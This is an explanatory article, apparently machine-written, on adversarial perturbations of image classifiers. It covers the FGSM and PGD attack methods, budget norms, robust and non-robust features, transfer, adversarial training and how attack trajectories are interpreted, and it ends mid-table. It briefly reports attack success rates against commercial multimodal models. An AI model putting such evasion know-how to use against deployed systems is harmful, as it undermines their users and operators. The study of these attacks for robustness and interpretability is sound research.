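# Interpreting adversarial perturbations and what they reveal about the features a model uses

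## What an adversarial perturbation is and what it might tell us

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In the best-known case, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon, though people still see the same panda. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes the making of such inputs as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input to a finished model without interfering with its training. The setting is called white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers.

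Security is the obvious reason to study these attacks, but they may also help us interpret models. An optimiser with access to a model's gradients moves towards the changes to which the model responds most strongly, so the resulting pattern might show what the model bases its decisions on. Researchers therefore record how perturbations develop from step to step, map where in the image they act, and look for recognisable patterns in them. The model may not actually use these patterns, and much of the difficulty in determining whether it does comes from how the terms are defined.

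Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first systematic account of the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture printed in the paper as an ostrich. They suspected that the networks compute a discontinuous function with blind spots. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and introduced a one-step attack.

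### The budget and the goal

An image can be written as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel and colour channel, each between 0 and 1. The perturbation is a second list $\delta$ of the same length, and the model receives $x+\delta$. A perturbation usually counts as small if its size, in a stated norm, is at most a budget $\varepsilon$, and the attacker may choose any $\delta$ within that budget. The maximum norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single number. The Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is ordinary length, the square root of the summed squares. The sum norm $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.

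*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models at the budgets used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In the maximum norm, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. CIFAR-10 also has a Euclidean track with a budget of 0.5. Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget.

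An attack also needs a goal. Let $y$ be the correct label, $\theta$ the model's trained parameters, and $L(\theta,x,y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the label $y$ less probability. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong class and looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

A targeted attack minimises $L(\theta,x+\delta,t)$ for a chosen wrong class $t$, under the same constraint. Szegedy and colleagues had instead searched for the shortest perturbation that makes the model predict $t$. The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks matters for interpretation because a targeted perturbation has to supply whatever the model uses as evidence for $t$, whereas an untargeted one may only weaken the evidence for $y$.

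### One step and many steps

The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each number in the image, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, $+1$ or $-1$ (and 0 where the gradient is exactly zero), and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ makes each change as large as allowed. The attack takes very little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

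Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how such small changes can add up to a wrong answer. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $w^\top\delta$. If there are $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting each input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of input values, even though none of them changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For example, a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the score changes by about 4.7. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically change the score by only about 0.012. A model can therefore classify an image correctly despite a good deal of random noise, yet misclassify it after a much smaller perturbation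 that follows the signs of the weights.

A deep network is only roughly linear, and its gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In the maximum norm its update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

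Here $x^t$ is the perturbed image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the image back within the budget if a step takes it outside. In the maximum norm, the projection clips each pixel's change to the budget. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.025. Four upward steps take the pixel to 0.60. A fifth would take it to 0.625, but the projection returns it to 0.60. A further clip keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the step has a minus sign and the loss uses the target class $t$ in place of the true label $y$.

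The sequence $x^0,x^1,\dots,x^T$ is the attack trajectory. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, records such trajectories with fairly typical settings. Each attack starts from a random point within the budget and takes 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget in size. The extra steps make the attack much stronger. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured a success rate of 49.2% for FGSM and 99.6% for a ten-step version with the same budget on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

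### One model, three pictures

We can use a linear model with three inputs to see how much the budget affects the shape of a perturbation. Suppose the score is $3x_1-x_2+0.5x_3$, so the weights are $(3,-1,0.5)$, and the budget is 0.1. The attacker wants to raise the score as much as possible.

| Norm that defines the budget | Best perturbation | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 |
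| Euclidean | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | about 0.32 |
| Sum | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.3 |

Under the maximum norm, each input can change by the full budget regardless of the others, so the best attack changes every input by that amount, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. Under the Euclidean norm, the inputs share one budget, and the best attack changes each input in proportion to its weight; *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives the closed forms. Under the sum norm, a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget on any input, so the best attack changes only the input whose weight is largest in magnitude. In each case, the largest gain is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, a rule that *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) derives for small perturbations of any smooth loss. The dual of the maximum norm is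 the sum norm, which gives $0.1\times(3+1+0.5)=0.45$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, which gives $0.1\times\sqrt{10.25}$. The dual of the sum norm is the maximum norm, which gives $0.1\times 3$.

Someone who used these perturbations to infer which inputs the model relies on would reach three different conclusions. The maximum-norm perturbation makes all the inputs seem equally important, although the first weight is six times the third. With the sum-norm perturbation, only one input seems to matter. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) describes the same shapes for real networks, where the gradient takes the place of the weights: equal changes everywhere, changes along the gradient, or changes to one or a few pixels.

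The image format also affects the best perturbation. Pixels cannot go above 1, and *Mind the box* (2021) proves that this limit spreads the best sum-norm step over more pixels. If $x_1$ is already 0.96, it can rise by only 0.04, so the attacker lowers $x_2$ by the remaining 0.06. The best perturbation becomes $(0.04,-0.06,0)$, even though the weights have not changed.

A gradient heat map colours each pixel by the size of the gradient there, which measures how strongly the model's score for a class would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. It describes sensitivity at one particular image. For the linear model above, it would show 3, 1 and 0.5. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which the heat map omits, so the two pictures can look quite different even for the same network and photograph.

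### Features, robust and non-robust

So far "what the model bases its decisions on" has been a loose phrase. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make it precise for a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is a function $f$ that turns an input into a real number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The furriness of an image would qualify. To test whether a feature is useful, we multiply its value by the label for each example and average the products over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. This average measures how well the feature correlates with the label, and the feature is $\rho$-useful if the average is no smaller than some positive number $\rho$. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation from the allowed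 set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, and the infimum is the lowest value an attacker can force on each example. A useful, non-robust feature passes the test on ordinary data but fails it under attack for every $\gamma\ge 0$, so an attacker can make the feature point, on average, to the wrong class.

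An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose images of one class are brighter than mid-grey by 0.02 in each of 10,000 pixels, and images of the other class are darker by the same amount, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 per pixel. A person would not see the difference, but averaging over the pixels shrinks the noise to 0.002, and the scaled average has a correlation of 0.995 with the label. A perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel can shift the average by 0.031, which lowers the correlation to −0.57. Suppose the images also contain one broad stroke that is brighter than mid-grey by 0.2 in one class and darker by 0.2 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the stroke as a whole. The stroke's correlation with the label is only 0.71, but the same attack lowers it only to 0.60. Training for accuracy would still tend to favour the invisible signal, because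 it predicts the label better on unperturbed images.

Ilyas and colleagues write the classifier itself as a weighted vote of features,

$$C(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(b+\sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big),$$

with $b$ a constant and $w_f$ the weight of each feature. In a deep network the features in this sum are the activations of the last layer but one. Ordinary training rewards correlation with the label and makes no distinction between robust and non-robust sources of it. On this account many perturbations succeed because they reverse signals that really do predict the class, a claim that Ilyas and colleagues support by training networks on images whose labels look wrong to people.

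The definitions have a gap, which the same paper acknowledges. Adding a useless but easily perturbed quantity to a robust feature can produce a sum that counts as useful and non-robust, even though everything predictive in it is robust. Usefulness also depends only on the data, not on any model, so a feature can predict the label very well even if a particular network doesn't use it. A model uses a feature only if its outputs on ordinary inputs depend on that feature.

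### Transfer and adversarial training

A perturbation transfers when it was made for one model and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with random noise as a control. Digits perturbed to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in a second network with narrower layers, while random noise 1.5 times as strong caused no errors. The transfer therefore depended on the direction of the perturbation.

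How often a perturbation made for one model fools another varies widely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step attack that succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, a network built on a different principle, 7.5% of the time. One-step FGSM was much weaker on ResNet-50 but transferred better, fooling VGG-16 54.6% of the time and the transformer 11.9%. Further optimisation against one model evidently fits the perturbation to that model's details. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also finds much stronger transfer within the ResNet family than from ResNets to transformers.

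Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these fragile signals misleads all of them. This is plausible, but a transfer rate alone is weak evidence for it, because an untargeted attack counts any mistake as a success, even when two models give different wrong answers. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* counts those disagreements separately, which is a sensible precaution before claiming that a perturbation has the same meaning for both models.

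Adversarial training uses attacks to make a model robust. It trains the model on perturbed inputs with their correct labels, and in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, usually PGD against the current parameters. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the worst perturbation the attack found. Some versions also train on clean images, and Durgule gives the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. The procedure penalises reliance on any signal that a perturbation within the budget can reverse.

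Adversarial training works up to a point. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack in 2017. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% under attack and scores 93.6% on clean images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports scaling experiments in which accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, partly because some of the perturbed images fool people as well. Bunzel also finds that defended models score 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. We would expect such a loss if non-robust features help on ordinary data.

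Adversarial training changes a network in ways that matter for interpretation. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed early on that an adversarially trained network's weights look more localised and easier to interpret, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that perturbations made on such networks transfer more widely than those made on standard ones. A striking picture obtained from an adversarially trained network is therefore evidence about that network, and can't be assumed to also describe the standard network that somebody wanted to understand.

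### Appearance, success and use

People looking at a picture of a perturbation can make claims about its appearance (it looks like static or feathers), its success (why it fools the model), or use (what the model relies on when nobody attacks it). It is easy to slide from the first kind of claim to the other two. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) quotes someone who teaches the subject as saying that comparing the images shows the differences but "it remains unclear why the model misclassifies them."

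Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model with one weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made 1.6% errors. The best maximum-norm perturbation for such a model is the sign of its weights, added or subtracted depending on the digit, and with $\varepsilon=0.25$ it raises the error rate to 99%. Although the reason this perturbation works is completely known, they judged that a human observer would not readily connect the pattern with 3s and 7s. This is partly because the best perturbation under this norm changes a pixel of negligible weight as much as a decisive one. A perturbation that looks like static therefore does not prove that the model ignores the shapes people see.

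A single image can have many different adversarial perturbations. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were nearly identical, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. A perturbation printed in a paper is therefore one sample from a large collection of about equally good attacks.

Knowing why an attack succeeds is not enough to determine what the model uses. If $x_1$ in the earlier example with weights $(3,-1,0.5)$ is a corner pixel that is black (value 0) in every ordinary image, its large weight never affects an ordinary answer. Training would not have corrected that weight, because its gradient is zero whenever the input is 0. Yet the maximum-norm attack gets 0.30 of its 0.45 gain from that pixel, the sum-norm attack gets all of its gain from it, and a gradient heat map would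 mark it as the most important pixel in the image.

Real networks have similar weaknesses. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish perturbations that change predictive features of the data from those that exploit a weakness in one set of trained weights. They call the second kind adversarial bugs, though "model-specific perturbations" is more descriptive, since these fool one trained model but not others trained the same way. Ilyas and colleagues also note that their results do not rule out other causes of vulnerability. A claim that a model uses a feature therefore needs evidence that the model's answers change as that feature varies across ordinary inputs.

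## Following a perturbation from step to step

A published picture of an attack usually shows only the final perturbation. Saving the whole attack trajectory takes little extra work, because the attack already computes the model's answer and gradient at every step. A researcher can then see when the model's answer changed and whether the perturbation kept its pattern afterwards. The trajectory also depends on the optimiser's settings, whose effects are easy to mistake for properties of the model.

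### What to record

Researchers start with images that the model classifies correctly, because a perturbation cannot cause an error that the model already makes. For each image, they save the original $x$, the starting point $x^0$ and every later image $x^t$, along with the budget, norm, step size and number of steps. They commonly take five measurements.

| Measurement | How to compute it at step $t$ | Attack settings that affect it |
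|---|---|---|
| Loss | $L(\theta,x^t,y)$ | Budget, number of steps |
| Gradient alignment | Cosine similarity of the gradients at $x^{t-1}$ and $x^t$ | Step size |
| First failure | Smallest $t$ at which the label is wrong | Step size, random start |
| Activation change | $\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert/\lVert a_t\rVert$ for a layer's activations $a_t$ | Step size, projection |
| Perturbation | Size $\lVert\delta^t\rVert$ and direction $\delta^t/\lVert\delta^t\rVert$, where $\delta^t=x^t-x$ | Norm, projection |

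Cosine similarity is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For successive gradients, it depends on the step size because they come from points one step apart. In the maximum norm, PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so some researchers compare the signs instead. If no entry is zero and a share $p$ of the signs flips from one step to the next, the cosine similarity of the signed gradients is $1-2p$.

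The size and direction of the perturbation need to be recorded separately. If a perturbation doubles in strength without changing its pattern, the difference between the old and new versions is large, but their cosine similarity is 1. All these measurements hold the model fixed, so they don't cover how perturbations change while a model is still training.

### Loss curves for three models

Durgule recorded trajectories for a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One copy of the network had standard training, and two had adversarial training with maximum-norm budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each copy, Durgule recorded one 20-step trajectory for each of 3,000 test images that the copy classified correctly. Durgule separately measured accuracy under attack on all 10,000 test images, counting an attack on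 an image as successful if it worked from any of three random starts.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under attack, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Under attack, $\varepsilon=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1-trained | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2-trained | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The standard model's average loss rose sharply during the attack, while the losses of the two adversarially trained models rose slowly to 0.388 and 0.440. The areas under their curves differed by about 13.7%. Durgule compares these small differences with the gap of almost 60 percentage points in the last column, and concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is.

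This conclusion does not follow, because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two models are about equally robust, at 72.98% and 75.26%, so we should expect similar curves. The 60-point gap appears only at a budget of 0.2. The standard model did differ from the other two in robustness at 0.1, and its loss rose far more steeply than theirs.

Durgule recorded trajectories at a budget of 0.2 but presents only those at 0.1, so the comparison that would test the claim is missing. The accuracies give a rough idea of what it would look like. At a budget of 0.2, the 0.1-trained model misclassifies about 90% of the images that it classifies correctly when clean. A misclassified image gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The model's average final loss would then be at least about 0.6, well above both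 printed values. The accuracies don't determine how high the 0.2-trained model's loss would go. The experiment does support the narrower but still useful point that a loss curve at one budget can be a poor guide to robustness at a larger one.

Gradient alignment differed much more between the two adversarially trained models. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the 0.1-trained model and 0.198 for the 0.2-trained model, although the paper's abstract calls the alignment patterns similar. For comparison, random directions in a 784-pixel image typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude. Durgule suggests that training with the wider budget flattened the loss surface, so the attack needed some steps to find a dominant direction. That may be right, but the two models were nearly equally robust at this budget, so the difference in alignment cannot be a measure of robustness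 there. Two models are also too few to tell whether alignment at a small budget predicts robustness at a larger one.

### How much the first failure adds

Durgule considers the number of steps to failure the most informative measurement. Most of the standard model's images failed right after the first update. The 0.1-trained model's failures were spread across the run, and many of the 0.2-trained model's images had not failed by the end. According to the paper, these distributions distinguish levels of robustness that are hard to tell apart in the loss curves.

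These trajectories also used a budget of 0.1, so the same objection applies. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy shows that about 85% of the 0.1-trained model's correctly classified images survive at this budget, against 89% for the 0.2-trained model. The recorded runs used one random start instead of three, which makes the attack weaker, so their survival rates should be at least about that high. At most about 450 of the 0.1-trained model's 3,000 images should therefore fail, and about 330 of the 0.2-trained model's. Because the gap between the models is only about four points at this budget, steps to failure can't reveal a 60-point gap.

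Part of the measurement's apparent advantage also follows from its definition, since the share of images that never fail is the accuracy under that attack. Only the timing of the failures is new information. The timing may well be useful, but Durgule compares the distributions by eye and does not show that timing separates models with the same final accuracy.

Earlier work used this count to measure an image's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) estimated closeness by the number of PGD steps for which an image kept its label, and gave closer images more weight in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, showed that the count can be misleading. For one image, PGD stalled around step 14 and never succeeded,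 so the image received the maximum count of 50 and looked robust. The model was fooled at step 15 by a variant of PGD that uses momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients, and searches for a good step size at each iteration. Images that shared the maximum count also ranged from safe to quite vulnerable. The paper proposes a continuous measure instead, the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable other class.

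Late failures are especially hard to read as distances because of the step size. With steps of a quarter of the budget, a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget in four steps, and one that starts at the opposite edge needs eight. If one image fails at step 8 and another at step 15, the attack took longer to find a combination of pixel changes that worked on the second, but the second is no farther from its original.

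### Runs that go round in a circle

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD in the maximum norm often returns to a perturbation it has already visited. It then repeats the same steps forever instead of settling, because with a fixed step size and no momentum, the next step depends only on the current point.

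Such a cycle can occur even in an image with two pixels. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the step size is 0.025, and the loss grows as the perturbation gets closer to (0.15, 0.06), which lies outside the budget.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to first pixel | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Change to second pixel | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.050 |

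The first pixel's gradient keeps pointing upwards, but from step 4 onwards the projection returns that pixel to 0.1. The best value for the second pixel is 0.06. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the second pixel moves by a full 0.025 however close it is to 0.06, and it alternates between 0.050 and 0.075. The point at step 6 is therefore the same as at step 4.

Real images behave in much the same way. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Doldo and colleagues found a run that entered a cycle of two perturbations after 845 steps and another that entered a cycle of four after 934. In a two-step cycle on the same network, the cosine similarity of successive signed gradients settled near 0.7, while signed gradients two steps apart were identical. By the formula $1-2p$, about 15% of the signs flip at each step. A colour value whose sign stays the same throughout the cycle must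 be stuck at a limit, or it would keep moving, so about 85% of the values no longer change. A smaller step size or momentum might well remove the steady 0.7, so it may not reflect a stable property of the network.

Doldo and colleagues ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps per image on 12 defended networks, with a step size of a quarter of the budget. On eight of the networks, failed attacks stopped at a cycle after a median of 33 to 88 steps. On two more, the medians were 442 and 578 steps, and on the remaining two, the median failed attack reached the limit without a cycle. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every network.

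An attack run that enters a cycle will never succeed, but another attack might still succeed on the same image. When Doldo and colleagues moved to a new random point after each cycle, accuracy under attack on seven CIFAR networks fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. Changing the attack algorithm can matter more. On CIFAR-100, a stronger combination of attacks gave accuracies that differed from PGD's by up to seven points.

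### Checking whether the optimiser is responsible

The most direct way to check whether a pattern in a trajectory comes from the optimiser is to repeat the attack with other settings, starting with the step size. In five examples from attacks on models that take both images and text, *Attention Hijacking* (2026) found that with a fixed step size the loss started to oscillate after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. Adding momentum did not stop the oscillation, but shrinking the steps during the run did. The model was the same throughout, so we can attribute the alternation to the step size.

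Auto-PGD, a popular variant of the attack, adjusts its step size during the run and adds momentum. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that the motive was PGD's lack of guaranteed convergence with a fixed step size. But a more sophisticated optimiser isn't always a stronger attack. In tests by Doldo and colleagues, plain PGD fooled five of seven CIFAR networks on more images than an unmodified Auto-PGD did, so a trajectory from a newer attack needs the same checks as one from plain PGD.

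Which point of the run a researcher examines also matters. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD implementations in four widely used software libraries returned the last point of a run even if that point no longer fooled the model and an earlier one had. Someone who studied only that last point would not know that the attack had succeeded earlier. The record should include the first point that fools the model, the best point and the last point.

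Pintor and colleagues also provide a test for runs that stopped too soon. For an attack that minimises its loss, let $m_i$ be the lowest loss found up to step $i$, with $m_0$ the loss at the start. After $n$ steps, the share of the total improvement that came in the last $k$ is

$$D=\frac{m_{n-k}-m_n}{m_0-m_n}.$$

Pintor and colleagues use $k=10$ and treat the run as unfinished if $D$ is 1% or more. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a simpler check: double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. Pintor and colleagues also test the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack could then turn the image into a real example of another class, so if it still fails, the optimiser is stuck.

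Repeating an attack from many random starting points and with several step sizes helps show whether a pattern comes from the optimiser. If the pattern keeps appearing, the model or the image is a more likely cause. The model may still not rely on the pattern in ordinary images, because this check only concerns how the attack succeeds.

### Activations that almost settle

The measurements so far concern the model's input and output, but Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) also measured activations inside the network in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*. They attacked two copies of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. At each step of the attack, they measured how much the activations entering every layer changed, relative to their size.

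| Relative change from the previous step | First recorded step | Third | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, image | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard model, layer 17 | 46.7% | 16.4% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Robust model, image | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Robust model, layer 17 | 9.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The first step changed the image by 1.2% in both cases. At layer 17, this became a 46.7% change in the standard model but only a 9.1% change in the adversarially trained one. The difference must come from the networks, since the relative change to the input was the same. Adversarial training made the deep layers much less sensitive to the attack.

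Hou and colleagues describe the activations as highly similar after a few steps. The change per step falls quickly and then levels off above zero. In the standard model, layer 17 still changes by almost 10% at every step, possibly because a fixed step size keeps the image moving. The image rows may also show the effect of the projection. If every pixel that still moves does so by a full step, the fall from 1.2% to 0.7% means that roughly a third of the pixels are still moving in the attack on the standard model, and the fall to 0.4% means that roughly a tenth are in the attack on the robust model. The others have presumably reached the edge of the budget. The estimate for the robust model is rough, but it is close to the 15% of signs that flip in the cycle Doldo and colleagues found.

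Hou and colleagues write that the gradients, too, quickly become very similar from step to step, but their figures for the standard model don't support this at the last layer, where the gradient changed by 76.8% at the first recorded step and still by 73.6% at the tenth. Near the input, the gradient settled, changing by only 1% to 3% after the first few steps. Whether a trajectory has "converged" therefore depends on which layer and which quantity a researcher tracks.

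The aim was to save computation by reusing a layer's old output whenever its input had barely changed. In adversarial training, one setting used 45% of the full-precision computation, and the resulting model had 48.78% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.75% for the ordinary procedure. Many of the small late changes evidently did little to make the attack more useful for training.

When an attack runs for many steps on an undefended network, most of those steps come after it has succeeded. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Later steps still raise the loss, often by making the model more confident in a wrong answer. To find out what first changed the answer, a researcher should therefore look at the perturbation around the first failure, because the final one may contain much that wasn't needed.

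### Direction first, size later

If a perturbation's direction is set early and only its size grows after that, a picture from an early step would already show the pattern that matters. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report curves of this kind for patches in a robot's camera image. A patch replaces a small region of the image and can change its pixels by any amount. The measurements are of the output of the visual encoder, the network that turns the camera image into numbers for the control model.

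Lu and colleagues tracked three optimisation runs of 500 steps, each from a different random start, on 48 camera images. At each checkpoint, they averaged the patch's effect on the encoder's output over 12 images from one task and compared this average with the effect on 36 images from other tasks. Within 25 steps, the cosine similarity had reached at least 0.964 in all three runs. The effective rank, which estimates how many separate directions the 48 effects cover, had fallen below 1.39; a rank of 1 would mean they all share one direction. By then, the effect on the first task's images had reached only about 12% of its final size, and later optimisation mostly made it larger.

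The early agreement between images is convincing, since it appears from three random starts and extends to tasks that were not used in the optimisation. Clean images from different tasks had a similarity of only 0.371 in the encoder's output, so the agreement does not simply reflect similar scenes. Lu and colleagues also conclude that the optimisation first establishes a shared direction and then mainly strengthens it. Their curves do not quite show this, because they compute a new average at every checkpoint. The 48 effects could agree with one another at both step 25 and step 500 even if their shared direction had changed in between. Comparing the average effect at step 25 with the one at step 500 would show whether it had. Comparing the average effects between runs would show whether all three starts led to the same direction, which would be better evidence that the direction is a property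 of the encoder.

### Do early steps transfer better?

Another way to compare early and late steps is to test how well their perturbations transfer to other models. If early steps reverse signals that many models share and late ones exploit the details of a single model, an early perturbation would be better evidence about features of the data. The first experiments seemed to support this. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked four ImageNet networks and tested each perturbation on the other three. One-step FGSM transferred better than a ten-step version in 10 of the 12 pairs. For example, perturbations made for Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time with one step and 22.8% with ten. Dong and colleagues argue that the ten-step attack overfits the model it was made for.

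In the same experiment, a ten-step attack with momentum raised the figure to 48.8%, which complicates that explanation because more steps evidently need not reduce transfer. Momentum preserves some of the early gradients' influence, which fits the idea that they are the valuable ones. But it also averages out fluctuations between steps, which might improve transfer even if early gradients are no more useful than later ones.

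Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, tried to isolate the early gradients. Before the main attack, they ran extra rounds close to the original image and used the gradients from those rounds as the attack's initial momentum. One extra round clearly improved transfer, and the benefit levelled off after about five. They take this as evidence that gradients near the original image transfer best. But the experiment compares more rounds with fewer, not early gradients with an equal number of late ones, so averaging could again explain at least part of the gain.

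Longer attacks give a mixed picture:

- *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) found that going from 10 to 50 steps raised transfer to undefended networks by 6.9% on average. Against defended networks, transfer with one of its attacks first rose and then fell.
- *LGV* (2022) found that the transfer of perturbations made on one ordinary network peaked around 50 steps for all of its target networks.
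- *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) measured targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. One of its stronger baseline attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time after 10 steps, 5.7% after 100 and 5.8% after 400.
- *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on six commercial models that take both images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then dipped to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500.

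Transfer often improves for tens or even hundreds of steps before it levels off or declines, so early steps don't generally transfer better. The turning point depends on the attack and the target model. The comparison between one and ten steps also doesn't show how transfer changes along one trajectory, because FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget in a single direction, while the first step of a ten-step attack may use only a tenth of it. An early perturbation can transfer poorly just because it is still small. A fairer test would scale the perturbations from all steps of one run to the same size before trying them on another model.

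The region under attack can also change during a run. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) shows the perturbation of a photograph containing a table at each of ten steps. Large changes covered the table at steps 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, but not at step 7. The paper attributes this instability to the image's growing distance from natural photographs, and a modified attack produced a much steadier sequence on the same photograph. The region that stands out in a picture of a perturbation may therefore depend on the step and the attack, which is another reason to map a model's local predictions at every step, not only the last.

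## Where in the image a perturbation acts

When researchers say that a perturbation acts on a face or a table, they may have any of three kinds of map in mind.

| Map | What it shows at each location | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Change map | How much the attack altered the image | Subtract the original image from the perturbed one |
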